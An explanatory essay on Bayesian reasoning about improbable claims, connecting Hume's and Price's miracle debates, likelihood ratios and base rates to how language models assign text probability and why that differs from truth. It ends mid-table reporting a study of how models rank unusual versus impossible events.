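# Should language models treat low prior probability as evidence against a claim?

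## Prior probability, evidence and the probability of text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow others. Many people also use them to check whether something is true. Predicting text and judging truth overlap because much text is accurate, but likely text isn't always true, and this difference matters most for claims that sound strange.

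On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela (reported in EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, which debunks fake pictures of the event). When Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, the reply began "That didn’t happen" (quoted in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, 2026). Doubting strange reports is usually sensible, but here it led ChatGPT to deny a true one. When is a claim's improbability a good reason to doubt it, and do language models apply that reason correctly?

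### Bayes' rule in odds and in logarithms

The prior probability of a claim is its probability given background knowledge, before considering the evidence at hand. The posterior probability is its probability after taking that evidence into account. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave its probability unchanged.

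The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The proof starts from the definition of conditional probability, which gives the posterior probability of a claim H given evidence E as P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E). The same formula holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(E), which is often the hardest quantity to estimate.

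If evidence is 100 times more probable when a claim is true than when it is false, it raises prior odds of 1 to 999 to posterior odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. The claim is still probably false, despite the strong evidence. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%. Two newspapers that copied the same wire story would count as only one piece of evidence, because their reports are not independent. In general, a claim's probability exceeds 50% only when the combined likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against it, here 999.

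Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. The example starts at about −10 bits, gains 6.6 and ends at −3.3. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends this form because it shows that the strength of evidence does not depend on the prior. An observation twice as probable if the claim is true than under its negation adds one bit, whether the listener began at even odds or at a million to one against. The log scale also shows the problem with treating a claim as impossible. A probability of zero corresponds to minus infinity bits, which no finite amount of evidence can raise.

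The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse: a person's total evidence for a hypothesis, which the posterior reflects, and the incremental evidence that a new fact provides. The increment, here called support, is how far the evidence raises the odds, as measured by the likelihood ratio. In the encyclopedia's example, a randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% probability of dying during the year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, which is considerable support, but the probability is still only 8.2%.

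The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the prior and assuming that strong evidence for a claim gives it a high posterior probability. Arbital illustrates it with unsourced figures for an HIV screening test for blood donors. About 1 donor in 100,000 has the virus. The test is positive for 99.7% of infected people and 0.2% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 500. A donor who tests positive has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being infected.

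The opposite mistake is to see that the posterior is still low and conclude that there was no evidence at all. This mistake gets less attention but matters more when an improbable claim is true. Someone who makes it discards the 500-to-1 test result, so when a second, independent test comes back positive, they start again from 1 in 100,000 instead of from 1 in 200.

Strictly speaking, then, a low prior is not evidence against a claim. It is the place where the calculation starts, and it should enter once. Consider a reader who begins at 1 to 999 and then, because the claim sounded unlikely, also marks the evidence down from a likelihood ratio of 100 to one of 10. That reader ends at 1% instead of 9%, having charged the claim twice for the same improbability. (The markdown is legitimate if the oddity of the claim bears on how likely the source was to produce a false report, as it can with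 testimony.)

In the Bayesian account that the encyclopedia describes, evidence supports a hypothesis relative to a person's existing degrees of belief, or priors. Two people can agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data and still disagree about whether it is true, because their priors differ. This can happen without either of them making an error, since one may have read last week's news and the other may not.

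### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model computes a different kind of probability. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes the preceding words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

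The same numbers give a probability for any string of words, because the chain rule lets one multiply them together:

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

That product is the text probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give a small example. Their model bases each word's probability only on the word before it, using frequencies from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. For "I want English food", the factors are 0.25 (a sentence opens with "I"), 0.33 ("want" follows "I"), 0.0011 ("English" follows "want"), 0.5 ("food" follows "English") and 0.68 (the sentence ends after "food"). The product is 0.000031. Replacing "English" with "Chinese" gives about 0.00019 from their table of frequencies, which is six times as high.

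Jurafsky and Martin suggest that such a difference may be cultural, because more people in Berkeley were looking for Chinese food. That would be an odd reason to disbelieve a customer who asks for English food.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so unlikely text has high surprisal. It adds up over tokens, as log-odds add up over pieces of evidence. "I want English food" has a surprisal of about 15 bits, and the word "English" contributes nearly 10 of them. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so adding words can never make a text more probable. Comparing the raw probabilities of a short sentence and a long one therefore mostly compares their lengths.

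Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the surprisal per token and taking the exponential. The restaurant sentence has five steps, counting the stop, and averages 3 bits per step, so its perplexity is 2 to the power of 3, or 8. A model that divided probability equally among eight words at every step would have the same perplexity. Modern models use tens or hundreds of thousands of previous tokens instead of one word, but the definitions are the same. Surprisal and perplexity depend on the model as well as the text, so restaurant talk will have much higher perplexity under a model trained only on contracts.

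These formulas contain no term for whether a sentence is true, but truth affects the probabilities indirectly. A model predicts the last word of "The square root of 4 is" better if it has learned some arithmetic, and Jurafsky and Martin argue that models acquire enormous amounts of knowledge this way. They also give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". From enough sentences like that one, a model may come to associate professors only with men. Training reinforces the arithmetic and the association in the same way, because both improve prediction.

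### From text predictor to assistant

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to talk to. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable guess about what comes next in a list of exercises. Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, it learns to predict good responses to instructions. In preference alignment, developers show it pairs of responses and train it to give more probability to the one that people, or another model, preferred. In a further stage, they reward answers that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

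Preference alignment does not always reward truth. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a training pair in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies", but it was chosen because the alternative was only "Yes".

This later training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the change with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the frequencies in faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model rewarded for predicting the next toss correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its probability for the word should be close to 1. Neither model is mistaken about the coin. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers make a category error when they read an assistant's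 output probabilities as its confidence and then diagnose overconfidence.

The argument concerns ideal models. Real ones are somewhere in between, partly because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained state. How far a particular assistant has moved has to be measured. Still, the coin example is enough to show that a probability from the output layer has to be interpreted before anyone can call it a degree of belief.

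Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability in words or figures, since an accurate predictor can answer "60%" without distorting anything. They concede that such statements are often poorly calibrated, so that claims rated 70% do not turn out true 70% of the time. A stated probability is also text, and it depends on how the question is asked. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore fixes the wording, layout and permitted answers of its experiment in advance. It treats the result as a distribution over verbal responses, from which a posterior has to be worked out indirectly.

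An assistant's training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. For the version of ChatGPT that Wired questioned, the cutoff was September 2024, according to CJR. Many assistants can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents, often through a web search, and placing them in the model's input. In Bayesian terms, the cutoff limits the background knowledge behind the model's priors, and retrieval adds new evidence. CJR explains that platforms run live search only for some queries because it is slow and costly. Without it, the model can rely on little except old background knowledge and the wording of the user's question.

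### Three meanings of "low probability"

Someone who says a model gives a claim a low probability could mean that people rarely write the sentence, that people rarely assert the claim, or that the claim is unlikely to be true.

A sentence can be rare for reasons unrelated to its content. Wagner and Abend point out that a language model splits probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", although both report the same event. Researchers can add up the probabilities of phrasings that share a meaning. This works for simple paraphrases, but it is unclear how to count a phrase like "probably heads".

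Adding up the probabilities of a claim's phrasings shows at best how often people assert it, and people do not assert everything they know. Linguists call this reporting bias, and it makes the most ordinary facts look rare. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

People's answers to direct questions are a better guide to opinion than what they write unprompted, but opinion can be wrong too. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 10% held that the Earth is flat. A model that matched the population would give that claim a probability of 10%, while a model that had learned from the scientific evidence would put it close to zero. Matching the population can also make a probability too low, because very few people assert a discovery in its first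 week, however good the evidence is.

The prior in Bayes' rule is the probability that the claim is true, not the probability of the text that states it. Text probability can stand in for it when writers report events faithfully and about as often as the events occur. Wagner and Abend think this rarely holds outside toy settings. That seems right for exact probabilities but slightly too strong for rough ones. A model that assigns "France" a higher probability than "Spain" after "Paris is the capital of" has learned something true from what people write. Text probability is least reliable as a substitute when a fact is too ordinary to mention, too new to have reached the training data, or too unpopular to be widely repeated.

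Judging a model's doubts therefore requires distinguishing the three meanings. A chatbot that denies a true report may be reacting to an unusual string of words or to a claim that few people have made, or it may have a reasonable prior but lack the evidence that would overturn it. The denial reads the same in all three cases, but a search engine would help only in the third.

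## When improbability should count against a claim

For an ideal reasoner, a low prior lowers the posterior and means the claim needs more evidence, but it does not weaken the evidence itself. Eighteenth-century philosophers and mathematicians debated this when arguing over reports of miracles, and their examples are still among the clearest.

### Hume's argument from uniform experience

In his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", David Hume starts from the principle that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and that evidence about things a person hasn't seen comes from experience. People trust testimony, for example, because they have usually found witnesses to be right. When a witness reports something unusual, people's experience of how often such witnesses tell the truth conflicts with their experience of how often such things happen. The conflict is most extreme for a miracle, which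 Hume defines as a violation of a law of nature, because "uniform experience" supports those laws. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event.

In one sense, a low prior is evidence against a claim, because it often summarises past evidence. A very long record of dead people staying dead is good evidence that the next one will too, so it counts against a reported resurrection, but it should count only once. Suppose a listener begins at even odds on some event, and past experience then favours "no" by 999 to 1. A witness reports the event, with a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises the odds from 1:999 to 99:999, a probability of about 9%. If the listener then applies the 999 again because the event is so unusual, the probability drops to about 1 in 10,000. The listener has multiplied the prior log-odds by two, where Bayes'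 rule requires one. Researchers can measure this factor, called the prior weight, in language models.

People who count a low prior twice usually do so unknowingly, by discounting the evidence because the claim sounds unlikely. A useful check is to ask how often this source would produce this report if the event had not happened. The event's rarity alone doesn't determine that rate.

Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), accuses Hume of "illicit double counting". Hume adds to his maxim that even successful testimony gives only the assurance that remains after deducting the weaker side. Earman objects that if the testimony has made the miracle more probable than not, that probability already takes the contrary experience into account, so there is nothing left to deduct. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives a more charitable reading of a similar passage slightly earlier in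 Hume's essay. On his reading, Hume weighs the testimony taken by itself against experience of the event, and the deduction is that weighing. If the maxim means the same thing, Hume is innocent of this charge, though double counting is a mistake whether or not he made it.

Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and says that the prince reasoned justly. The prince had seen only liquid water, and only in a warm climate. Earman replies that the prince must have had other relevant experience, because vapour condenses and molten metal hardens as they cool, even in India. The prince should have given solid water a low probability, but one clearly above zero. Earman also thinks that Hume's account of induction turns uniform experience into certainty, in which case no number of travellers could have convinced the prince. Millican rejects this reading and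 cites a letter of 1761 in which Hume allows a stronger proof to overcome a weaker one. A language model asked about events after its training cutoff is in something like the prince's position, because it has plenty of uniform experience but none from the period in question.

People can agree on a general rule and still disagree about an exception to it. Millican points out in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that a Christian agrees that the dead generally stay dead but believes that God made an exception, so more examples of the rule won't settle the disagreement. Millican thinks the relevant background is the record of supernatural claims as a whole, in which he finds no case that has clearly survived objective scrutiny. Judging how improbable a claim is therefore requires first deciding which past cases resemble it.

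### Price's lottery objection

Hume's maxim seems to assume that a given kind of testimony has a fixed reliability, whatever it reports. Millican formalizes this assumption by letting m be the prior probability of the event and f the probability that this kind of testimony is false. A true report of the event then has probability m × (1 − f), and a false report has probability (1 − m) × f. The true report is more probable exactly when f is less than m, which means the testimony is wrong less often than the event happens.

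Treating low prior probability as evidence against a claim is correct for yes-or-no questions. In Millican's example, a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it errs once in 1,000. A patient who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Millican credits Hume with recognising the base-rate fallacy more than two centuries before psychologists made it famous.

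Richard Price, the minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, saw that the maxim fails in other cases. In his *Four Dissertations* (1767), he observed that people constantly accept extremely improbable facts on slight testimony, as they do when they read the winning number of a large lottery in a newspaper. Price concluded, in a passage Millican quotes, that "Improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He thought that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, anything that witness reports has a probability of nine in ten.

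Millican's example is the 1967 Grand National, a British horse race that the 100-to-1 outsider Foinavon won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Suppose, ungenerously, that BBC radio gets one such announcement in 20 wrong. The prior probability that this horse would win after this accident at this fence was far below 1 in 20, so Hume's maxim implies that listeners should have disbelieved the BBC. But they were right to believe it, because if a favourite had won an uneventful race, an announcer might have made a mistake but would have been very unlikely to make this particular one.

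### How a source's false reports are spread

Hume's maxim leaves out how a source's false reports are distributed over the possible false answers. The effect of this distribution is easy to calculate.

Suppose a yes-or-no event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a witness is right 99% of the time whether or not it happened. If the witness says it happened, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, and the event's probability rises to about 9%.

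Now take a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The same witness says that ticket 79 won. The prior odds are again 1 to 999. If ticket 79 won, the witness says so with probability 0.99. If some other ticket won, the witness makes a mistake with probability 0.01, but that mistake also has to land on 79. Let q be the share of false reports that would name ticket 79 when it has lost. Then:

likelihood ratio = 0.99 / (0.01 × q) = 99 / q

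posterior odds = (1 / 999) × (99 / q)

If the witness's mistakes fall evenly on the 999 wrong tickets, q is 1/999. The two 999s cancel, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1, or 99%. The size of the lottery doesn't affect this result. With a million tickets, the prior would be a thousand times lower, but the posterior would still be 99%. But if the witness owns ticket 79 and would name it in every false report, q is 1 and the probability falls back to 9%.

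| Share of false reports naming ticket 79 | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 999 | 98,901 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 91% |
| 10% | 990 | 50% |
| 50% | 198 | 17% |
| 100% | 99 | 9% |

In every row, the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the witness is right 99% of the time. The rows differ only in how the witness's errors are distributed, and this determines how much the improbability matters.

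In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814) works through the same contrast with a witness who lies one time in ten. If this witness has no favourite among 1,000 numbers and announces 79, the announcement is true with probability 9/10, as Price said. If the witness has a stake in 79 and would choose it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace then replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white ball. A witness who sees a black ball and lies can only say "white", so an announcement of white is true with probability 9/1008, less than 1%. Price's conclusion holds for the witness with no favourite number, but he was wrong to generalise from it.

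Millican therefore corrects Hume's maxim so that testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that same event would be even less probable than the event. The 10% row of the table is at this threshold, because the witness wrongly names ticket 79 about once in 1,000 draws, which is also how often the ticket wins.

The repaired maxim is less convenient than the original, because applying it takes knowledge of what sources get wrong and in which direction. Millican remarks that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch won't mistake a log for a monster exactly as often as a monster for a log. Hume knew this too, and the second part of his essay describes people's love of wonder and the temptation to invent miracles for a holy cause. Strangeness can therefore be a legitimate reason to doubt a report when liars and enthusiasts prefer to tell strange stories. Rarity alone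 isn't a reason for doubt. Ticket 79 rarely wins, but its win makes a poor story, and nobody without a stake in it has a reason to invent it.

A low prior can even make agreement between witnesses more convincing. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses with reliabilities of 9/10 and 7/10 independently report that someone drew number 2 from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, they are right with probability 21/22. If it held 100, the probability rises to 2079/2080, because two independent liars would seldom choose the same one of the 99 wrong numbers. This advantage disappears if they agreed on a story beforehand.

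### When a story discredits its teller

Some claims are so improbable that they seem to give us reason to doubt the person who makes them. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, imagines a man called Henry who says he has met Woody Allen in a bookshop, Desmond Tutu on a plane and Osama bin Laden in a Beirut disco. As the list grows, Henry's friends stop believing any of it. Fogelin concludes that if testimony is improbable enough, whatever makes it so, we have reason to reject it and revise our opinion of the witness.

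McGrew tests this with numbers in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*. She assigns a prior of 1% to each encounter and to the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. Henry tells a given story 80% of the time if he is a liar or if the encounter happened, and never otherwise. After his first story, the encounter and the liar hypothesis each have a probability of just over 50%. (The two can add up to more than 100% because a liar might also have met Woody Allen.) After the second story, the liar hypothesis has a probability of about 99%, and each encounter has a probability of about 2%. After the third, the liar hypothesis is at about 99.99%, and each encounter is barely above its 1% prior.

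Fogelin's argument overlooks that a report can make the speaker look less honest and still make the event more probable, as Henry's first story did. Henry's credibility collapsed later because he told several unrelated stories. If they were all true, each would need its own coincidence, whereas the single hypothesis that Henry lies accounts for all of them. McGrew argues that this reasoning doesn't apply to one report of one event, however improbable the event is.

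Her model also shows how little the strength of the evidence depends on the prior. If the first encounter happened, Henry tells the story 80% of the time. If it didn't, he tells it only if he is a liar, and the probability of that is 0.8%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100. If the prior of the encounter is lowered from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the ratio is still 100, but the posterior is about 1 in 10,000 and Henry is almost certainly a liar. His friends can reasonably dismiss the story, even though hearing it should make them consider the encounter about 100 times more probable than before.

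Independent witnesses can together provide strong evidence even when each is unreliable. Earman shows that they need only be more likely to report an event when it happened than when it didn't. If each would report it 80% of the time when it happened and 60% of the time when it didn't, each report has a likelihood ratio of only 4/3. But the ratios multiply, so 25 such reports outweigh prior odds of 999 to 1 against the event.

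Earman nevertheless says that he wouldn't believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, though pieces of a flying saucer might sway him. People who report abductions often describe similar captors and medical examinations. Earman takes this as evidence of what they have seen on television. A shared culture concentrates false reports on the same answer, much as a bet concentrates them on ticket 79, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

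### Support, posterior probability and surprise

Henry's friends need to distinguish the posterior from support. In the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the first "firmness" and the second "increase in firmness", although he measured the increase by a difference in probabilities instead of a likelihood ratio.

An example from the philosopher of science Karl Popper shows why a claim's probability can't stand in for the support that evidence gives it. Someone rolls a fair die and reveals only that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable.

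The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. They measured it in decibans rather than bits, and every ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The prior is about −30 decibans, to which testimony about the yes-or-no event adds 20, and testimony about the lottery adds 50 if the witness's errors are spread evenly.

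The weight of evidence for a claim does not depend on the claim's own prior, but it can depend on the priors of its rivals. "Ticket 79 lost" covers 999 different results, and the probability of the witness's report if ticket 79 lost is an average over those results, weighted by how probable each one is. Judging evidence therefore still requires background knowledge.

Support also helps explain why only some improbable events are surprising. Any exact sequence of heads and tails in 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, yet most people would inspect the coin after 20 heads in a row and not after a particular jumble of heads and tails. Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), and George Schlesinger, in *The Sweep of Probability* (1991), argue that an improbable event is surprising only if some rival hypothesis, not too improbable itself, would make it much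 more probable.

Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. If a coin picked at random lands heads 20 times in a row, the odds are about 105 to 1 that it has two heads. A particular jumbled sequence of 20 heads and tails is just as improbable with a fair coin, but it rules out a two-headed coin and doesn't point to another explanation. A trickster could have rigged the coin to produce that exact sequence, but could also have chosen any of about a million others, so this explanation gets only a tiny share of the prior probability of trickery. McGrew makes a similar comparison with lotteries. Someone who wins three 100-ticket lotteries in a row invites more suspicion than someone who wins a single million-ticket lottery, though both are equally improbable if the draws are fair.

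High surprisal is not by itself a reason for a language model to doubt a claim. A model that expected fair coin tosses would assign 20 bits of surprisal to twenty heads in a row and 20 bits to any particular mixed sequence of twenty tosses. Surprisal doesn't show whether another explanation would have predicted the text better.

The same holds for testimony. Laplace wouldn't have believed a man who said he had thrown a hundred dice and all had landed on the same face. If the man had read out a list of a hundred mixed results, he would have been reporting something even less probable, but nobody would have objected. Laplace adds that he would accept the matching dice, despite their extreme improbability, if he had watched the throw himself and carefully ruled out hallucination and deception.

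A theory can also have a low prior simply because it makes more claims, and so can be false in more ways. "The planets move in ellipses" cannot be more probable than "the planets move in closed curves", because every ellipse is a closed curve. Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists want informative theories and must therefore want improbable ones, and he took this as a reason not to judge theories by their probability.

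A Bayesian can accept his premise without accepting his conclusion. The theory of ellipses always has the lower posterior of the two, but it makes more exact predictions, so it can gain far more support when those predictions succeed. Detail in news reports works similarly. The horse's name and the fence number lowered the prior of the Grand National story, but they also made it very unlikely that a mistaken report would tell that exact story.

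### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), and people now often use it to explain why they reject a claim. The idea is much older. Deming (2016) notes in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that the clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes asked for "extraordinary proof" of extraordinary facts in 1740.

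The blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defends the slogan in its title by deriving it from Bayes' rule. It defines an extraordinary claim as one whose probability on background information is far below one half. Evidence is extraordinary if the claim predicts it so much better than rival explanations do that this offsets the low prior. According to the post, what counts as extraordinary varies from person to person. For example, a healing attributed to the Virgin Mary is more extraordinary to a naturalist than to a Catholic.

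On this reading, the evidence doesn't have to look impressive. One line in a newspaper reporting the winning number can have a likelihood ratio of nearly 100,000. The slogan is misleading when people take it to demand a special kind of evidence, or when they call whatever sounds odd to them "extraordinary".

Deming objects to this misuse. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming thinks scientists have exploited the lack of a definition to dismiss anomalies and defend majority opinion. His main example is a 2007 proposal that a comet or asteroid caused an abrupt cooling 12,900 years ago. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim, although its supporters could point to glass and carbon spherules, iridium and traces of widespread fires in sediments of the right age. Deming has a point even if the impact hypothesis is wrong, because calling it extraordinary provides neither a prior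 nor an estimate of how well other explanations account for the spherules.

His own definition is less convincing, because it counts observations like votes and Bayes' rule does not. He takes Hume to mean that a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it, and that extraordinary evidence is a larger number of observations supporting it. By this definition, if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that a piece of lead stayed in the air. Under Bayes' rule, if the million falls put the odds against an exception at a million to one, three independent observations with likelihood ratios of 100 each would bring the claim to even odds.

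Deming also requires the contrary observations to come from identical circumstances, so almost nothing new counts as extraordinary by his standard. He says that a claim of cold fusion is not extraordinary unless the same apparatus has already failed many times. But background knowledge from related cases can also count for or against a claim. Nuclear physics gave people reasons to doubt cold fusion before anyone had switched on the apparatus, and condensing vapour gave the Indian prince some reason to expect ice.

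Earman thinks the slogan is true but not very useful. He says both sides in the eighteenth-century debate already knew that miracles needed very strong evidence, and some believers thought they had it. Showing they were wrong takes "difficult and delicate empirical investigations" into particular cases, and no maxim can replace those. Millican accepts that Hume found no all-purpose argument against improbable testimony, but he values the reminder that base rates matter, because most people neglect them when they see a striking test result.

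These positions are compatible. The slogan tells us how large a likelihood ratio a claim needs, but we can judge whether the evidence supplies it only if we know about the source. The report that US forces had captured Venezuela's president had a low prior, so it needed a high ratio. Whether the evidence was strong enough depended on how likely several news organisations, each doing its own reporting, would be to announce such a capture if it had not happened.

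## What a model's text probability says about truth

To apply Bayes' rule to a strange report, a reader needs a prior for the event. A language model most directly supplies the text probability of a sentence describing the event, which depends on what people write about and how they phrase it, as well as on what is true.

### Subject, claim and wording

Suppose a writer first settles on a subject, then on a claim about it, and then on the words. The probability of the resulting sentence is a product of three factors:

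P(sentence) = P(subject) × P(claim given subject) × P(words given claim)

The proverb "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false, and the sentence "Bolts hit New York's Empire State Building some two dozen times in an average year" is true. The numbers below are invented to show how the factors combine.

| | The proverb (false) | The Empire State Building (true) |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is about lightning | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
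| It makes this claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| It uses these words | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Text probability | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

The false sentence is 20 million times as probable as the true one, a gap of about 24 bits of surprisal. The claim accounts for about 7 of those bits and the wording for nearly 18. A proverb has one standard form, while people can phrase a statistic in a huge number of ways, each with a tiny share of the probability. Rewording the true sentence could change its text probability enormously without making the fact any more or less credible.

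Truth affects the probability of a claim about a subject only to the extent that people assert true claims more often than false ones. In a conversation, the user's question already fixes the subject, but the probability of an answer still depends on how often people make that claim and how often they word it that way. Both also affect any confidence score computed from the probability of the answer's words.

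Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use a similar decomposition to study grammar. In their model, a string's probability is a sum over the messages m that it might express, and over whether the writer expressed the message grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

P(string) = Σ P(string given m and g) × P(g given m) × P(m)

Hu and colleagues treat the choice between equivalent phrasings as part of the message, so their P(m) contains all three factors from the lightning example. A probable message can outweigh a grammatical mistake. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because writers on Earth seldom mean more than one moon. Hu and colleagues therefore expect that no probability threshold will reliably separate good grammar from bad.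 We can judge grammar by comparing the probabilities of two sentences only if they have nearly the same message. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this.

The same precaution helps when judging whether a claim is true. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" share a subject and almost all their words, so the ratio of their probabilities mostly reflects how often people assert each claim. A threshold on raw probability would be much less useful, because the proverb would pass any threshold that the Empire State Building sentence passed.

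An answer's probability is split among its different wordings, so a wrong answer with only one common name can get a higher probability than any single wording of a right answer with several. Ari Holtzman and colleagues named this problem "surface form competition" in 2021. They proposed dividing each option's probability given the question by its probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task. The result measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, which removes some of the advantage of common words.

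### Popular falsehoods and unreported facts

Even after controlling for subject and wording, the probability a model gives a claim depends on what people choose to assert. TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, tests models on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. We would expect this if larger models were better at imitating human text, including its mistakes. These results are weak evidence about current assistants, which have had much more training in answering questions.

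*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) explains that in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a model's choice is the option with the highest probability given the question. Under the strictest scoring rule, a model gets credit only if every correct answer has a higher probability than every incorrect one. A model can lose credit because one correct answer is clumsily worded, so the score reflects awkward phrasing as well as popular misconceptions.

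Widely repeated mistakes make some false claims too probable. Reporting bias makes ordinary facts look rare, and it can also make rare events look common. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described this bias in 2013, found that "murdered" appeared several times as often as "blinked" in a very large collection of writing.

Suppose an event happens on one occasion in 1,000. Writers report it half the times it happens, but report only one in 1,000 of the occasions when it doesn't happen. In a million occasions, the 1,000 events produce 500 reports and the 999,000 uneventful occasions produce 999. About a third of the reports describe the event, so a model that matched the text would give it a probability of about 33% instead of 0.1%.

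Text can overrepresent rare kinds of event, yet a model trained on it can give very little probability to a true report of any particular one. For example, a model trained on news may make plane crashes seem common, but it will still assign a low text probability to a sentence that names the airline, the field where the plane came down and the number of survivors.

### Impossible and merely unusual events

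If text probability were a good guide to what can happen, language models should at least assign higher probability to unusual events than to impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The title refers to Holmes's rule that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be true.

The study compared sentences that differ in one word. In one set, the discoverer of the cure for a disease is a doctor, a patient, a guest, a medication or a stamp. A doctor is typical, and a patient or a guest is unusual but possible. A medication or a stamp is impossible, because only something alive can discover a cure. "Doctor", "patient" and "medication" are also related in meaning to cures and diseases, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

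Each English comparison had 154 sentence pairs and each Mandarin one had 57. Michaelov and colleagues say they tested 35 models, though their table of English results lists 40. All were base models, which have only been pretrained, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model was correct if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of scores across models in English and uses words from the example to label the categories.

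| Should be more probable | Should be less probable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (impossible, related) | 86–98% |
| doctor (typical) | guest (unusual, unrelated) | 94–100% |
| doctor (typical) | patient (unusual, related) | 70–90% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (impossible, related) | 69–79% |
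| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (impossible, unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (impossible, related) | 17–43% |

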